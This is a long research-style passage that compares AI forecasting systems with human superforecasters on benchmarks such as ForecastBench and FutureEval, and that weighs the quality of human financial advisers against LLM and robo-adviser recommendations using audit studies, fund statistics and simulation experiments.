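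A little evidence is also available on current superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that their forecasts for 16 races, taken the day before the November election, had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket, a prediction market. One race was still undecided, but they would lead whichever way it went. Their lead of about 0.015 is close to the 0.017 by which the 2024 group beat the markets on ForecastBench, so superforecasters may not have changed much. But all 16 races were part of one election, and the superforecasters were more confident than the market about several Democrats who won, so they may only have been right about a single national swing.

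Good Judgment's complaint about working conditions is stronger. The superforecasters in 2024 answered many questions in little time, worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports an average of about eight people per question. A small commercial project would have at least 16, with structured ways of combining and challenging their views. ForecastBench therefore doesn't show that AI can match a well-run team of superforecasters.

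Others think the comparison is unfair to AI. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results pointed out that they compared a single model with a group of people, and the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than any one member. This objection applies to GPT-4.5 but not to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models. The parity result is best understood as a combined AI forecast matching a small group of superforecasters who mostly worked separately.

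### Repeated entries and looking things up

AI developers can enter many systems, which gives them more chances to score well by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) cites a forecaster who warned that one of these systems would eventually pass the human score by chance. Something like this happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table that covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters.

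For this reason, one AI system in first place is weak evidence, including Cassi's lead on market questions. But luck is a poor explanation for the preliminary July table, in which 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Some of the 17 came from the same developers and probably make similar errors, so they amount to fewer than 17 independent results. Even so, the change since April is large.

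Good Judgment also objects that many questions reward looking up data. A model can check the history of hundreds of statistics in the time a person takes to check a few, and developers can now practise on the published question templates. Even some market questions reward looking up data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A high score on ForecastBench therefore isn't good evidence that AI can judge an unprecedented political crisis. But an accurate inflation forecast is just as useful whether it came from judgement or from a thorough search.

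### Do AI systems just copy the market?

For market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the market's price from about ten days before the deadline, and some models have copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, where 1 is a perfect match, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact price. Part of its high score in 2025 therefore came from the traders' forecasts.

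Dominus compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate, after correcting for the number of tests. None was significantly more accurate. The comparison used the market price on the day of the deadline, which was more accurate than the older price in the prompt (an average Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084), so Dominus isn't quite right to describe the 442 as having done worse than the price they were given. A separate count in the same analysis uses the older price, and shows that 204 of 273 entries on the leaderboard (75%) did no better than they would have done by copying it.

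Two entries came close to clearly beating the market. Cassi's system was ahead by 0.022 and the superforecasters by 0.017. Either lead would count as significant if it were the only one tested. Dominus argues that we can treat each lead as if it were, because other people had singled out both entries weeks before the analysis. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out for already doing well on the same leaderboard.

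Most AI entries therefore add nothing to the market's judgement. The claim that AI systems match superforecasters still holds, because the superforecasters saw the prices too. One of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Cassi's system also checks its own forecast against the market price and reconsiders if the two are far apart. This step improved its score by nearly 0.01.

Many of the questions people ask a chatbot have no market price, and models forecast much worse without one. ForecastBench ran its own plain models on the same market questions with and without the price. On its scale, perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. The models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so almost all of their apparent skill came from the price. These runs included older models that couldn't search the news, so they understate what current chatbots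 can do.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and predicted US interest-rate decisions only as well as the market did. The company says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. Moving from 92% to 100% improves a correct forecast's Brier score by only 0.0064, while a wrong forecast at 100% gets the worst possible score.

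### Bots against Pro forecasters

The newspaper tested its AI system on past decisions, a method called backtesting. Before the 2026 results, several papers had used backtests to claim that AI matched top forecasters. Metaculus distrusts backtests because a model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it in a search result with the wrong date (*AI Forecasting in 2026*, 2026). On old ForecastBench questions, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 against 0.111 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. Its developers found that 1.65% of its search results leaked later information, and a few leaked answers could produce a lead that small.

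Metaculus avoids this problem, and the frozen baseline too, by giving people and AI systems the same new questions at the same time. Its contests, called FutureEval, pit ten Pro forecasters against "bots", programs that use LLMs to forecast automatically. In early 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots couldn't see those forecasts or the discussion. To pick a bot team, Metaculus ranked the bots on questions that the Pros didn't answer and took the top ten. It then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

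The head-to-head score for each question is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pros, respectively, gave to what actually happened. Suppose the bot team gives an event an 80% chance and the Pros give it 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about +13. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.2/0.3), or about −41. The final result is the average score across all questions, so zero means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the Pros did better.

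| Season | Bot team's score | Were the Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference, so the Pros' lead is no evidence that they were better forecasters.

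The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, then closed most of the gap with the Pros between mid-2025 and early 2026. The bots and the Pros had only 99 questions in common in the spring contest, but that was enough to rule out a gap as large as the earlier ones. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so at the low end the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 5% lower than the Pros did. When Good Judgment wrote in July that the Pros had won every contest by a large margin, Metaculus had not yet published the spring results.

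The Pros were more accurate on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots did better, their margin was often larger. The bots beat the Pros on numeric questions and did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although there were few questions of each type.

Individual bots do less well than the bot team. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. In spring, nine Pros beat every bot. Luck affects individual rankings more than team results, but combining forecasts also improves accuracy, as it did with Tetlock's hedgehogs. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

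Adding weaker bots makes a team worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the top ten had been in 2024. Someone who picks a bot at random has no reason to expect Pro-level forecasts.

### The Metaculus Cup

AI's clearest win came in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI systems. In the spring 2026 Cup, which had about 50 questions, people took first and second place and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August. In September, AI systems finished first and second, the first time an AI had won (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*; Hindustan Times, 2026, *Artificial intelligence now beats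 some of the best human forecasters*).

De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. With about 50 questions and many strong entrants, the winner needs luck as well as skill. Developers also enter several systems, which gives AI more chances at first place. AI systems came out on top in the Cup, but in FutureEval that same summer, four Pros finished ahead of every bot. The two used different questions and different people, so both results can be right.

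### Specially built systems and plain chatbots

The systems that did best in these contests are more elaborate than ordinary chatbots. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce a final answer. GreeneiBot2, which won the bot contest in spring 2026, runs several kinds of research at once and can take screenshots of the web page that will be used to settle a question.

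Metaculus also enters plain bots, which all use the same prompt of about 30 lines. It includes an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. One of these bots came first in early 2025, and the best one came second out of 96 in the following contest. In spring 2026 the best came 18th out of 173, the first time none had reached the top ten.

Part of this difference came from newer models. The best plain bot used GPT-5.1, while most of the leading developers who answered a survey were using GPT-5.4. But the five best specially built bots also beat a plain bot in an autumn 2025 comparison in which all of them used GPT-5. Metaculus estimates that building a good system around a model improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

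Plain bots are closer to what the public uses, but they still have advantages over a typical chat. They search the news for every question and combine five forecasts, while most people ask once and take the first answer. In May 2026, Metaculus estimated that the best plain model trailed the Pros by about as much as GPT-4o trailed GPT-5.1, and projected that plain models would catch up around June 2027. People now use newer models, so the gap has probably narrowed.

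A plain bot's apparent skill also depends on which people it is compared with. In the spring 2026 Cup, one based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But most entrants skipped many of the questions. Among the 54 who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot still ranked 33rd, which put it in the bottom half.

Specially built systems needn't be complicated or expensive. In late 2025, xAI gave its model web search and other standard tools, had it make eight forecasts and averaged them. The result tied with Cassi's more elaborate system for second place on ForecastBench. The better prize-winning bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 contest cost about $1.40 per question. A company could offer forecasts of this quality to the public, but a user can't assume that a chatbot does all this in the background.

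### From contest questions to advice

Some forecasting skill carries over directly to advice. Someone deciding whether to fix a mortgage rate needs to know where interest rates are likely to go, and a system that forecasts them as well as the market is a good source. But the fixed rates lenders offer already reflect what the market expects, so the forecast alone won't show which deal is better. That also depends on whether the borrower could afford higher payments.

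Contest questions also specify what event to predict, by when, and what counts as a yes. A person who asks whether to leave a job hasn't specified any of that, so the adviser has to work out which predictions matter. Good Judgment reported in April 2026 that AI was still poor at a similar task, writing forecasting questions. Some of the questions AI systems wrote relied on data that doesn't exist, and others had ambiguous conditions. Good Judgment ran these trials itself, and it sells question writing as a service.

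Advice also requires different information from forecasting. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled. On harder questions, the best bots gain a lot from reading the news and official documents. But a chatbot advising a steelworker on a pension transfer can't learn from those sources whether the steelworker has a serious illness or a partner with a good pension. It has to ask, and neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval tests whether it does.

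An accurate probability may also be hard to use. De Neufville points out that people making a decision need to know why something is likely, what would make it less likely and how their other options compare. A panel of human forecasters is usually too slow and expensive to do this for one person, whereas AI could do it cheaply. De Neufville therefore expects AI to make forecasting useful to many more people. But both contests score only the forecasts, so a system could win either one while giving misleading explanations.

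## How good is the financial advice people get from professionals?

Financial advisers rarely state probabilities, so researchers can't give them Brier scores and instead look at what they recommend and what happens to their clients' money. An adviser may pick investments, fit a plan to the client's circumstances, and keep the client to that plan when markets fall. The same adviser can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Researchers have studied how well advisers pick investments for a long time and in detail, but far fewer studies cover the other two jobs.

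### Picking investments

An active fund pays managers to choose shares or bonds that they expect to do well. An index fund holds what is in a market index such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which produces that index, regularly counts how many active funds trail their benchmarks. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. In 2025, 79% did, which the company ranked as the fourth-worst result in 25 years.

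Over the ten years to the end of 2025, 88% of active emerging-market funds trailed their index, as did 86% of active funds investing in large American companies, according to Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*. Some active funds did better in early 2026, when only 38% of emerging-market funds trailed, for example, but six months is too short to show skill.

Good fund managers are also hard to pick in advance. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that only 4.5% of large-company funds that started in the top half of the rankings stayed there in each of the next four years. If each year's ranking were a coin toss, 6.25% would have stayed, so a fund's past success was no better a guide than a market commentator's.

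Costs are a large part of the reason. All investors together own the whole market, so before costs their average return is the market's return. Index funds earn roughly that return, so actively managed money must average roughly the same before costs. If the market returns 7% in a year, active management costs 1% and an index fund costs 0.1%, the average active investor earns 6% and the index investor earns 6.9%. Managers' skill doesn't change this average, because one active investor can beat the market only if another does worse than the market.

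Bond funds fit this explanation well. Over ten years, 38% of them trailed their benchmarks before fees and 73% did after fees. Bond funds have similar returns, so a small fee can move a fund from just above its benchmark to just below it.

Fees explain the results of share funds less well. Among funds investing in large American companies, 78% trailed even before fees, although that figure covers fewer funds than the 86%. Ganti and colleagues conclude that fees alone can't explain the result. Their before-fee figures add back only a fund's annual charges, so trading costs still reduce its returns. Another likely reason is that a few giant companies can supply much of an index's gain. Most managers who hold less of those companies will then trail, and a few who hold more will be far ahead.

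Pension funds and other institutions can negotiate lower fees than the public and have staff to choose managers, but their average account in large American companies also trailed the S&P 500. It earned 13.5% a year before fees over the decade, against 14.8% for the index. At those rates, $10,000 would have grown to about $35,500 in the account and $39,800 in the index.

S&P Dow Jones Indices has a commercial interest in this comparison because fund companies pay to use its indices. Investors also can't buy an index for free. The research company Morningstar avoids this second problem by comparing active funds with passive funds that people can actually buy. Its ten-year results, reported in InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026), are similar. For picking investments, a cheap index fund is therefore the demanding baseline, and most professionals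 fall short of it.

### What advisers tell people who walk in

Most advisers recommend funds that others run, and ideally choose a mix that suits the client. To find out what advisers recommend, researchers have sent trained people to pose as clients, a method called an audit study.

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) gave their visitors different portfolios to show to advisers. Some portfolios reflected a habit that tends to earn advisers money, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others offered advisers little income, such as those made up of very cheap index funds or with a large holding in one company's shares. The advisers failed to correct the visitors' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that earned advisers money. They encouraged visitors to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to visitors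 who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. A real client with such a portfolio would probably have done better to ignore the advice.

A later audit in Hong Kong measured how often advisers give poor advice. For *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (2024), Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues arranged 463 visits to 65 firms in 2018 and 2019. Every visitor said they wanted to invest the same sum for retirement over the same number of years. In 38% of visits, the adviser recommended only individual risky securities, such as shares in particular companies, and in 39%, only local investments.

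Bhattacharya and colleagues count both kinds of advice as poor for any client, even one who enjoys risk. If a single company fails, its shareholders lose money, and the market doesn't pay them extra for that risk because they could have avoided it by spreading their money. A bold investor can get a higher expected return from a diversified but riskier portfolio. This test can be used to judge advice without knowing everything about the client, but it catches only crude errors. An adviser could recommend an expensive global fund to someone who should have paid off a credit card first and still pass.

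Both audits also stop after one meeting. Some advisers may improve their recommendations once they know a client better, and some real clients would ignore a bad recommendation. In 30% of the Hong Kong visits, the adviser recommended no specific product at all, often because the firm only carried out trades or wanted the visitor to open an account first.

### Do advisers believe their own advice?

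The usual explanation for expensive advice is a conflict of interest, since many advisers earn commission on what they sell and may recommend what pays them best. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, tested this by looking at what advisers did with their own savings. Two Canadian firms supplied records from 1999 to 2013 on 488,263 clients and on 3,276 advisers who kept a personal account at their firm.

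| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly charge on funds bought | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share of money in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Yearly turnover in ordinary accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly turnover in retirement accounts | 31% | 39% |

The advisers invested much as their clients did, and if anything slightly worse. They bought expensive active funds, chased recent winners and traded more often. They kept doing this after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that many advisers sincerely believe in strategies that lose money.

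With those strategies, clients earned about 3% a year less after fund charges than benchmarks with similar risk, and so did the advisers once their commissions were included. Before charges, neither group's returns could be distinguished from the benchmarks', so most of the shortfall came from fees. The 3% overstates what a better adviser could have saved clients, because the benchmarks have no fees and even a cheap index fund does. It is also measured against the benchmarks' returns, so clients' savings could still have grown.

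The misguided-belief explanation doesn't rule out conflicts of interest. A firm that profits from expensive funds might do best by hiring advisers who sincerely believe in them. Linnainmaa and colleagues raise this possibility but think it doesn't explain their data, because the advisers were independent franchisees whom the firms hardly screened.

The Hong Kong audit gives incentives a larger role. Securities firms keep the whole commission when a client trades shares, while financial planning firms keep only part of it and also earn money from other products. Advisers at securities firms recommended only individual risky securities in 41% of visits, against 25% at planning firms. Bhattacharya and colleagues doubt that ignorance explains the difference. Their stronger argument is that if securities firms had less competent staff, those staff should also have recommended only local investments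 more often, and they didn't. They also point out that all the advisers had passed a licensing exam, but this is weak evidence because the Canadian advisers had licences too.

Several governments have acted on the conflict-of-interest explanation. Australia banned commissions and similar payments in 2012, and Britain banned commissions in 2013. In the United States, the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2015 that eliminating conflicts of interest in advice would add one percentage point a year to returns on retirement accounts. If many advisers believe in what they sell, such rules will raise returns by less than that.

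### Different advice for women and men

The Hong Kong study was designed mainly to compare the advice that men and women received. Each visitor played a character with high or low confidence, high or low tolerance for risk, and plans to retire in Hong Kong or abroad. Men and women played every character, and the researchers assigned them to firms at random, so differences in advice can't be due to men and women asking for different things.

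Advisers at planning firms were more likely to tell women than men to buy only individual securities or only local ones. They gave this advice most often to women who seemed confident, willing to take risks or settled in Hong Kong. Securities firms gave worse advice overall but treated men and women alike. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that planners assume women know less about finance and so won't notice a poor recommendation. If planners simply disliked confident women, the same bias would probably have appeared at securities firms.

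Real meetings show a similar pattern. *Gender Differences in Financial Advice* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2025) studied about 27,000 meetings at a large German bank. Advisers were more likely to recommend the bank's own expensive mixed funds to women, and more likely to give men a rebate on sales fees. Female advisers discriminated less than male advisers.

These were real clients rather than actors, so the women might have wanted the expensive funds for reasons the records don't show. In an earlier version of the study, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues found some evidence against this. Women with more financial aptitude turned down recommendations more often, while men with more aptitude did not. If the funds had suited women's needs, the women best able to judge them should not have refused more often.

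The direction of the bias varies. In the audit by Mullainathan and colleagues, advisers discouraged women from buying active funds, which probably saved them money, but also steered them away from international funds and towards holding more cash and similar assets. An average score for human advisers can therefore hide differences in the advice given to people with the same needs. An AI system that matched the average would give some clients better advice than they get from human advisers, and others worse advice.

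### Misconduct and the right to complain

Poor advice is much more common than proven wrongdoing. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected the public records of about 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. They counted only serious entries, such as criminal and regulatory offences and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour. About 7% of advisers had at least one, and the rate of new misconduct was around 1% a year.

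Misconduct is concentrated among a minority of advisers. Roughly a third of those with a record had offended more than once, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with records. A later article, *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024), still put the share of advisers with a serious record at about one in fifteen.

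These figures exclude wrongdoing that nobody noticed or reported. That matters because misconduct was more common in counties with more elderly and less educated people, who may be less likely to recognise it. The figures also exclude legal but mediocre advice, so an adviser could put every client into funds that cost 2.4% a year and still have a clean record.

The same records show one advantage of using a human adviser: the client can seek compensation. The median settlement in the American data was $40,000. Settlements cost the industry almost half a billion dollars a year, while advisers helped to manage over $30 trillion. That comes to less than $2 a year for every $100,000 invested. A client in the Canadian study paid about $2,400 a year in fund charges on the same amount. Legal recourse can help clients whose advisers cheated them, but it does almost nothing to offset the ordinary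 cost of advice. In the British Steel pension cases, some clients who received unsuitable advice were not due any compensation.

### Why people pay for advice anyway

Trust may explain why so many people use financial advisers who charge high fees and whose picks do no better than an index. In *Money Doctors*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) compare advisers to family doctors. Patients follow a doctor's orders partly because they trust the doctor, and nervous savers may accept the risks of the stock market only if someone they trust is looking after them. In this theory, clients know they will do worse than the market after fees but still prefer that to investing alone.

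How good an adviser looks depends on what the client would otherwise have done. Suppose shares return 7% a year, following the adviser's recommendations takes 3 percentage points off that return, and a savings account pays 2%. After 20 years, £10,000 becomes about £21,900 with the adviser, compared with £38,700 in an index fund with no costs and £14,900 in the savings account. The adviser therefore looks terrible if the client would otherwise have bought the index fund, but quite good if they would have left the money in the bank.

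*Money Doctors* presents a mathematical model, so it shows that this could happen, not how often it does. The model also predicts that advisers will pander to clients' mistaken beliefs to keep their trust. The advisers in the audit who encouraged visitors to chase returns behaved this way.

Greig and colleagues (2025) report that clients also value emotional support. A person who sleeps better because an adviser answers the phone during a market crash has benefited, even if their portfolio hasn't grown. But clients' satisfaction is poor evidence that the advice was sound, since someone who trusts an adviser has little reason to check the fees.

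The Canadian data give little sign that emotional support also improves returns by keeping clients from buying after prices rise and selling after they fall. The average client bought funds that had beaten 60% of all funds in the previous year, and the advisers themselves chased winners slightly more. Advisers who invest this way are unlikely to talk their clients out of it.

### Would the clients have done worse alone?

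There is strong causal evidence that advisers change what people do. In the Canadian study, some clients had to switch advisers because theirs died, retired or left the industry. Most went with the rest of the adviser's clients to a colleague, so they had not chosen a new adviser who shared their tastes. Among these clients, their own habits alone explained 31% of the variation in how expensive their funds were, and adding the adviser's identity raised that to 48%.

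It is much less certain whether advisers leave people better off than they would have been alone. Neither the Canadian study nor the two audits had a comparison group without advisers. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite several studies in which funds sold by brokers and accounts run by advisers did worse than investments people chose for themselves. But people who manage their own money may already know more about investing. Only a long randomised trial that included people who never invest could settle the question.

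### Robo-advisers

Software was giving financial advice well before LLMs. A robo-adviser uses fixed rules to recommend a portfolio based on a client's answers about their goals and risk tolerance, or on what they already own. It can't hold a conversation or detect that a client has misunderstood a question, but it gives the same recommendation whenever the inputs are the same.

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a robo-advising tool at a brokerage in India. After investors who had held shares in only a few companies started using it, their portfolios became more diversified, less volatile and better performing. Investors who were already well diversified gained little and traded more. The tool also reduced, but didn't eliminate, some common mistakes, including chasing rising prices and selling winning shares while keeping losing ones.

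The people who adopted the tool had more money in their accounts and traded more than those who didn't, so the results may not apply to a beginner with small savings. But the results suggest that simple rules can correct the same errors that human advisers encouraged in the audits, which makes a robo-adviser a useful baseline for an LLM. A chatbot that only recommends a diversified portfolio to fit a stated risk tolerance is doing what older software already did. It has to do more to justify the extra risk of an invented fact or a confident mistake, such as asking about debts or explaining why the client shouldn't sell.

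### The typical adviser and the range around them

The typical adviser in these studies is honest, as far as official records show, and recommends actively managed funds that cost far more than an index fund. For clients in the Canadian study, the result was a shortfall of about 3% a year. That figure probably overstates the shortfall for clients today or in other countries, because the data end in 2013, when index funds had only about 1.5% of the Canadian fund market, compared with 9% in the United States. The audits detect only obvious mistakes, so there is no similar figure for how well the typical adviser fits a plan to a client.

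The quality of advice varies a great deal between groups of advisers, as it did between the steelworkers' advisers and the rest of the pension-transfer market.

| Measure | Better group | Worse group |
|---|---|---|
| US advisers with a misconduct record | About 1 in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors | More than 1 in 7 at Oppenheimer & Co. |
| Hong Kong visits that produced only individual risky securities | 25% at planning firms | 41% at securities firms |

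Individual advisers differ too. Linnainmaa and colleagues ranked the Canadian advisers by how well their own investments had done before fees. Clients of the bottom tenth earned 1.6 percentage points less than clients of the top tenth, which is a big difference over a working life. Even so, the top advisers' clients probably trailed the benchmarks, because that difference is only about half the average shortfall and nearly all of them were paying for active funds.

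A chatbot or even a leaflet could beat the typical adviser on cost by recommending a cheap index fund to everyone. That advice wouldn't help a client who first needs to pay off a debt or set aside cash for an emergency. Researchers have too little data on how well human advisers handle such needs to say what score an AI system would have to beat.

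## How does AI financial advice compare with that of human advisers?

LLMs tend to recommend the diversified funds that many human advisers pass over, but researchers have rarely compared the two on the same clients. The tests that do so cover one narrow task, deciding how much investment risk a client should take. Most LLMs recommended less risk than professionals did. Over 20 years, the most cautious LLM's advice would cost a client about as much as a typical adviser's fee.

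### The same clients, before and after fees

*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) describes an experiment with 190 advisers from private banks in Western Europe. Each adviser read profiles of ten fictional wealthy clients, with details such as age, income, spending and investment experience, and chose one of seven portfolios for each client, from 1 (the safest) to 7 (the riskiest). LLMs then chose from the same portfolios for the same clients. The 2025 draft tested only GPT-4o and a small Gemini model, but the published study tested nine LLMs, according to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026).

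Most of the LLMs chose safer portfolios than the advisers did and responded less to differences between clients. But some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' choices. Baeckström and Matkovskyy estimated that £100,000 would grow over 20 years to £230,700 under the average human recommendation and to £189,100 under the most cautious AI's, which is 18% less.

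These figures exclude advisers' fees. Growth from £100,000 to £230,700 in 20 years is a return of about 4.27% a year. A typical fee of 1% reduces that to 3.27%, so £100,000 grows to £190,300. The cautious AI's portfolio returns about 3.24% with no fee. The human advantage therefore shrinks from £41,600 to £1,200, and any fee above 1.03% eliminates it.

| Recommendation | Yearly fee | Return after fee | £100,000 after 20 years |
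|---|---|---|---|
| Average human adviser | None | 4.27% | £230,700 |
| Average human adviser | 0.5% | 3.77% | about £210,000 |
| Average human adviser | 1% | 3.27% | £190,300 |
| Average human adviser | 1.5% | 2.77% | about £173,000 |
| Most cautious AI | None | 3.24% | £189,100 |

Someone can therefore use the same experiment to argue that AI advice costs investors a fortune or that it costs them nothing, depending on whether they count fees. The figures before fees compare the recommendations, which is what a developer trying to improve a chatbot needs. A saver deciding whether to hire an adviser needs to compare what clients keep after fees, although that comparison assumes that someone using a chatbot will set up the portfolio and stick to it for 20 years without help.

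The fee matters even more for the less cautious models. If the version of GPT-5.2 that matched the advisers' choices also matched their average return, its users would end up with about £40,000 more than clients who paid 1% a year for the same portfolios.

However, final wealth is a poor measure of good advice. The estimates assume that riskier portfolios earn more, so an adviser who put all ten clients in portfolio 7 would have beaten everyone. In the 2025 draft, moving one step down the scale lowered the expected return by about one percentage point a year and barely changed long-term volatility, so on those assumptions caution is nearly always a mistake. The experiment shows that most LLMs recommended less risk than the advisers, but it can't show which of them judged the clients correctly.

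The advisers' judgement was also flawed, because those who took more risk with their own savings were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. In the draft, Gemini showed a similar bias when the prompt told it to adopt an adviser's personal profile. The bias disappeared when Baeckström and Matkovskyy removed the profile. People who ask a chatbot for advice don't normally supply such a profile, so this bias should matter less for them.

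The advisers answered in late 2019 and early 2020, years before anyone built the LLMs, so some of the gap between the two groups may reflect what has happened in markets since. In the draft, the LLMs also had to reply with only their choices and could not ask questions or explain their answers.

An earlier study found smaller differences. Thorsten Hens and Trine Nordlie asked bankers at one Swiss bank to rate the risk profiles of ten clients from 1 to 5, and paid them according to their answers. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, both now long outdated, rated each client 16 times. The bankers' and chatbots' scores did not differ significantly for about half the clients. The University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025) reports that the differences for the other clients had little economic effect.

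The bankers' scores varied more than the chatbots', partly because the bankers were different people, whereas the chatbot scores came from two systems answering repeatedly. But a client at the bank would face the same variation, because the quality of the advice would depend on which banker was free. Hens and Nordlie also found that the chatbots relied on general rules and missed details about individual clients, a weakness that an average score can hide.

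### A lifetime of following a chatbot's advice

Choosing among seven portfolios doesn't address how much to save, and most people aren't private-bank clients. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied what an LLM would tell ordinary people who asked in their own words. They had 1,000 US adults each write three messages, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. Removing unusable replies left 952 people.

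The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives, each starting at 22 with no savings. For every year of each life, they took the messages of a real respondent of similar age, income and job status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's, and sent the result to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the advice into dollar amounts. The simulation followed the advice exactly, then applied a year of pay changes, possible job loss and market returns.

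In one example, a 26-year-old earns $68,810 before tax, has $24,380 saved and wants to go out more without sacrificing those savings. GPT-5.2's advice included an emergency fund worth three to six months of expenses, automatic investments of 15% to 25% of pay, a separate account for fun, and low-cost, broad index funds for long-term money. The second model converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 for safe assets and $12,445 for diversified share funds.

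Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with what respondents said they already did with their money and with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and invest. No human advisers took part in the study. In life-cycle theory, people keep their spending fairly steady by saving while they earn and drawing on savings when they don't. They also hold fewer shares as they get older, because they have fewer years of wages ahead to make up for losses.

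The advice was a clear improvement by the first baseline. A third of respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, nearly everyone invested in the stock market, and nearly everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. GPT-5.2 recommended only small amounts of individual shares, cryptocurrency or gold, typically 2% to 3% of wealth for people who held any.

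The simulation is biased in favor of the advice, because the simulated people followed it every year from age 22, while the real respondents had faced unplanned expenses. A fairer comparison applies one round of advice to each respondent's current finances. That would raise the share of people who own any stocks by 5 to 10 percentage points and the average proportion of wealth in stocks by about 5 points. In the full simulation, the proportion of wealth in stocks rose by as much as 40 points.

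The advice did less well against life-cycle theory. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice was to cut their spending by about as much. Most had built up savings for this situation. Someone following the theory would have used those savings and hardly cut back.

GPT-5.2 also advised retired people to spend little. More than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were at or below 4% of savings a year, a popular rule of thumb among advisers. In the theoretical model, almost nobody withdrew so little. To reproduce the advice, the researchers had to assume that people value spending next year 3.4% more than the same spending this year, whereas economists normally assume they value it less. In defence of the advice, Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that people tend to save less than they are told to, so an ambitious target may bring them closer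 to the right amount.

GPT-5.2's advice also rarely included rebalancing, which means selling some of what has risen to restore the intended mix. Suppose a client wants 60% of $100,000 in shares, and shares then rise by 50% while everything else stays flat. The client now has $90,000 in shares out of $130,000, or 69%, and would need to sell $12,000 of shares to get back to 60%. The advice typically covered only where to put new savings, so clients' risk drifted with the market. Real households correct about half of this drift, according to earlier research the study cites, so on this point the advice was worse than what people already do.

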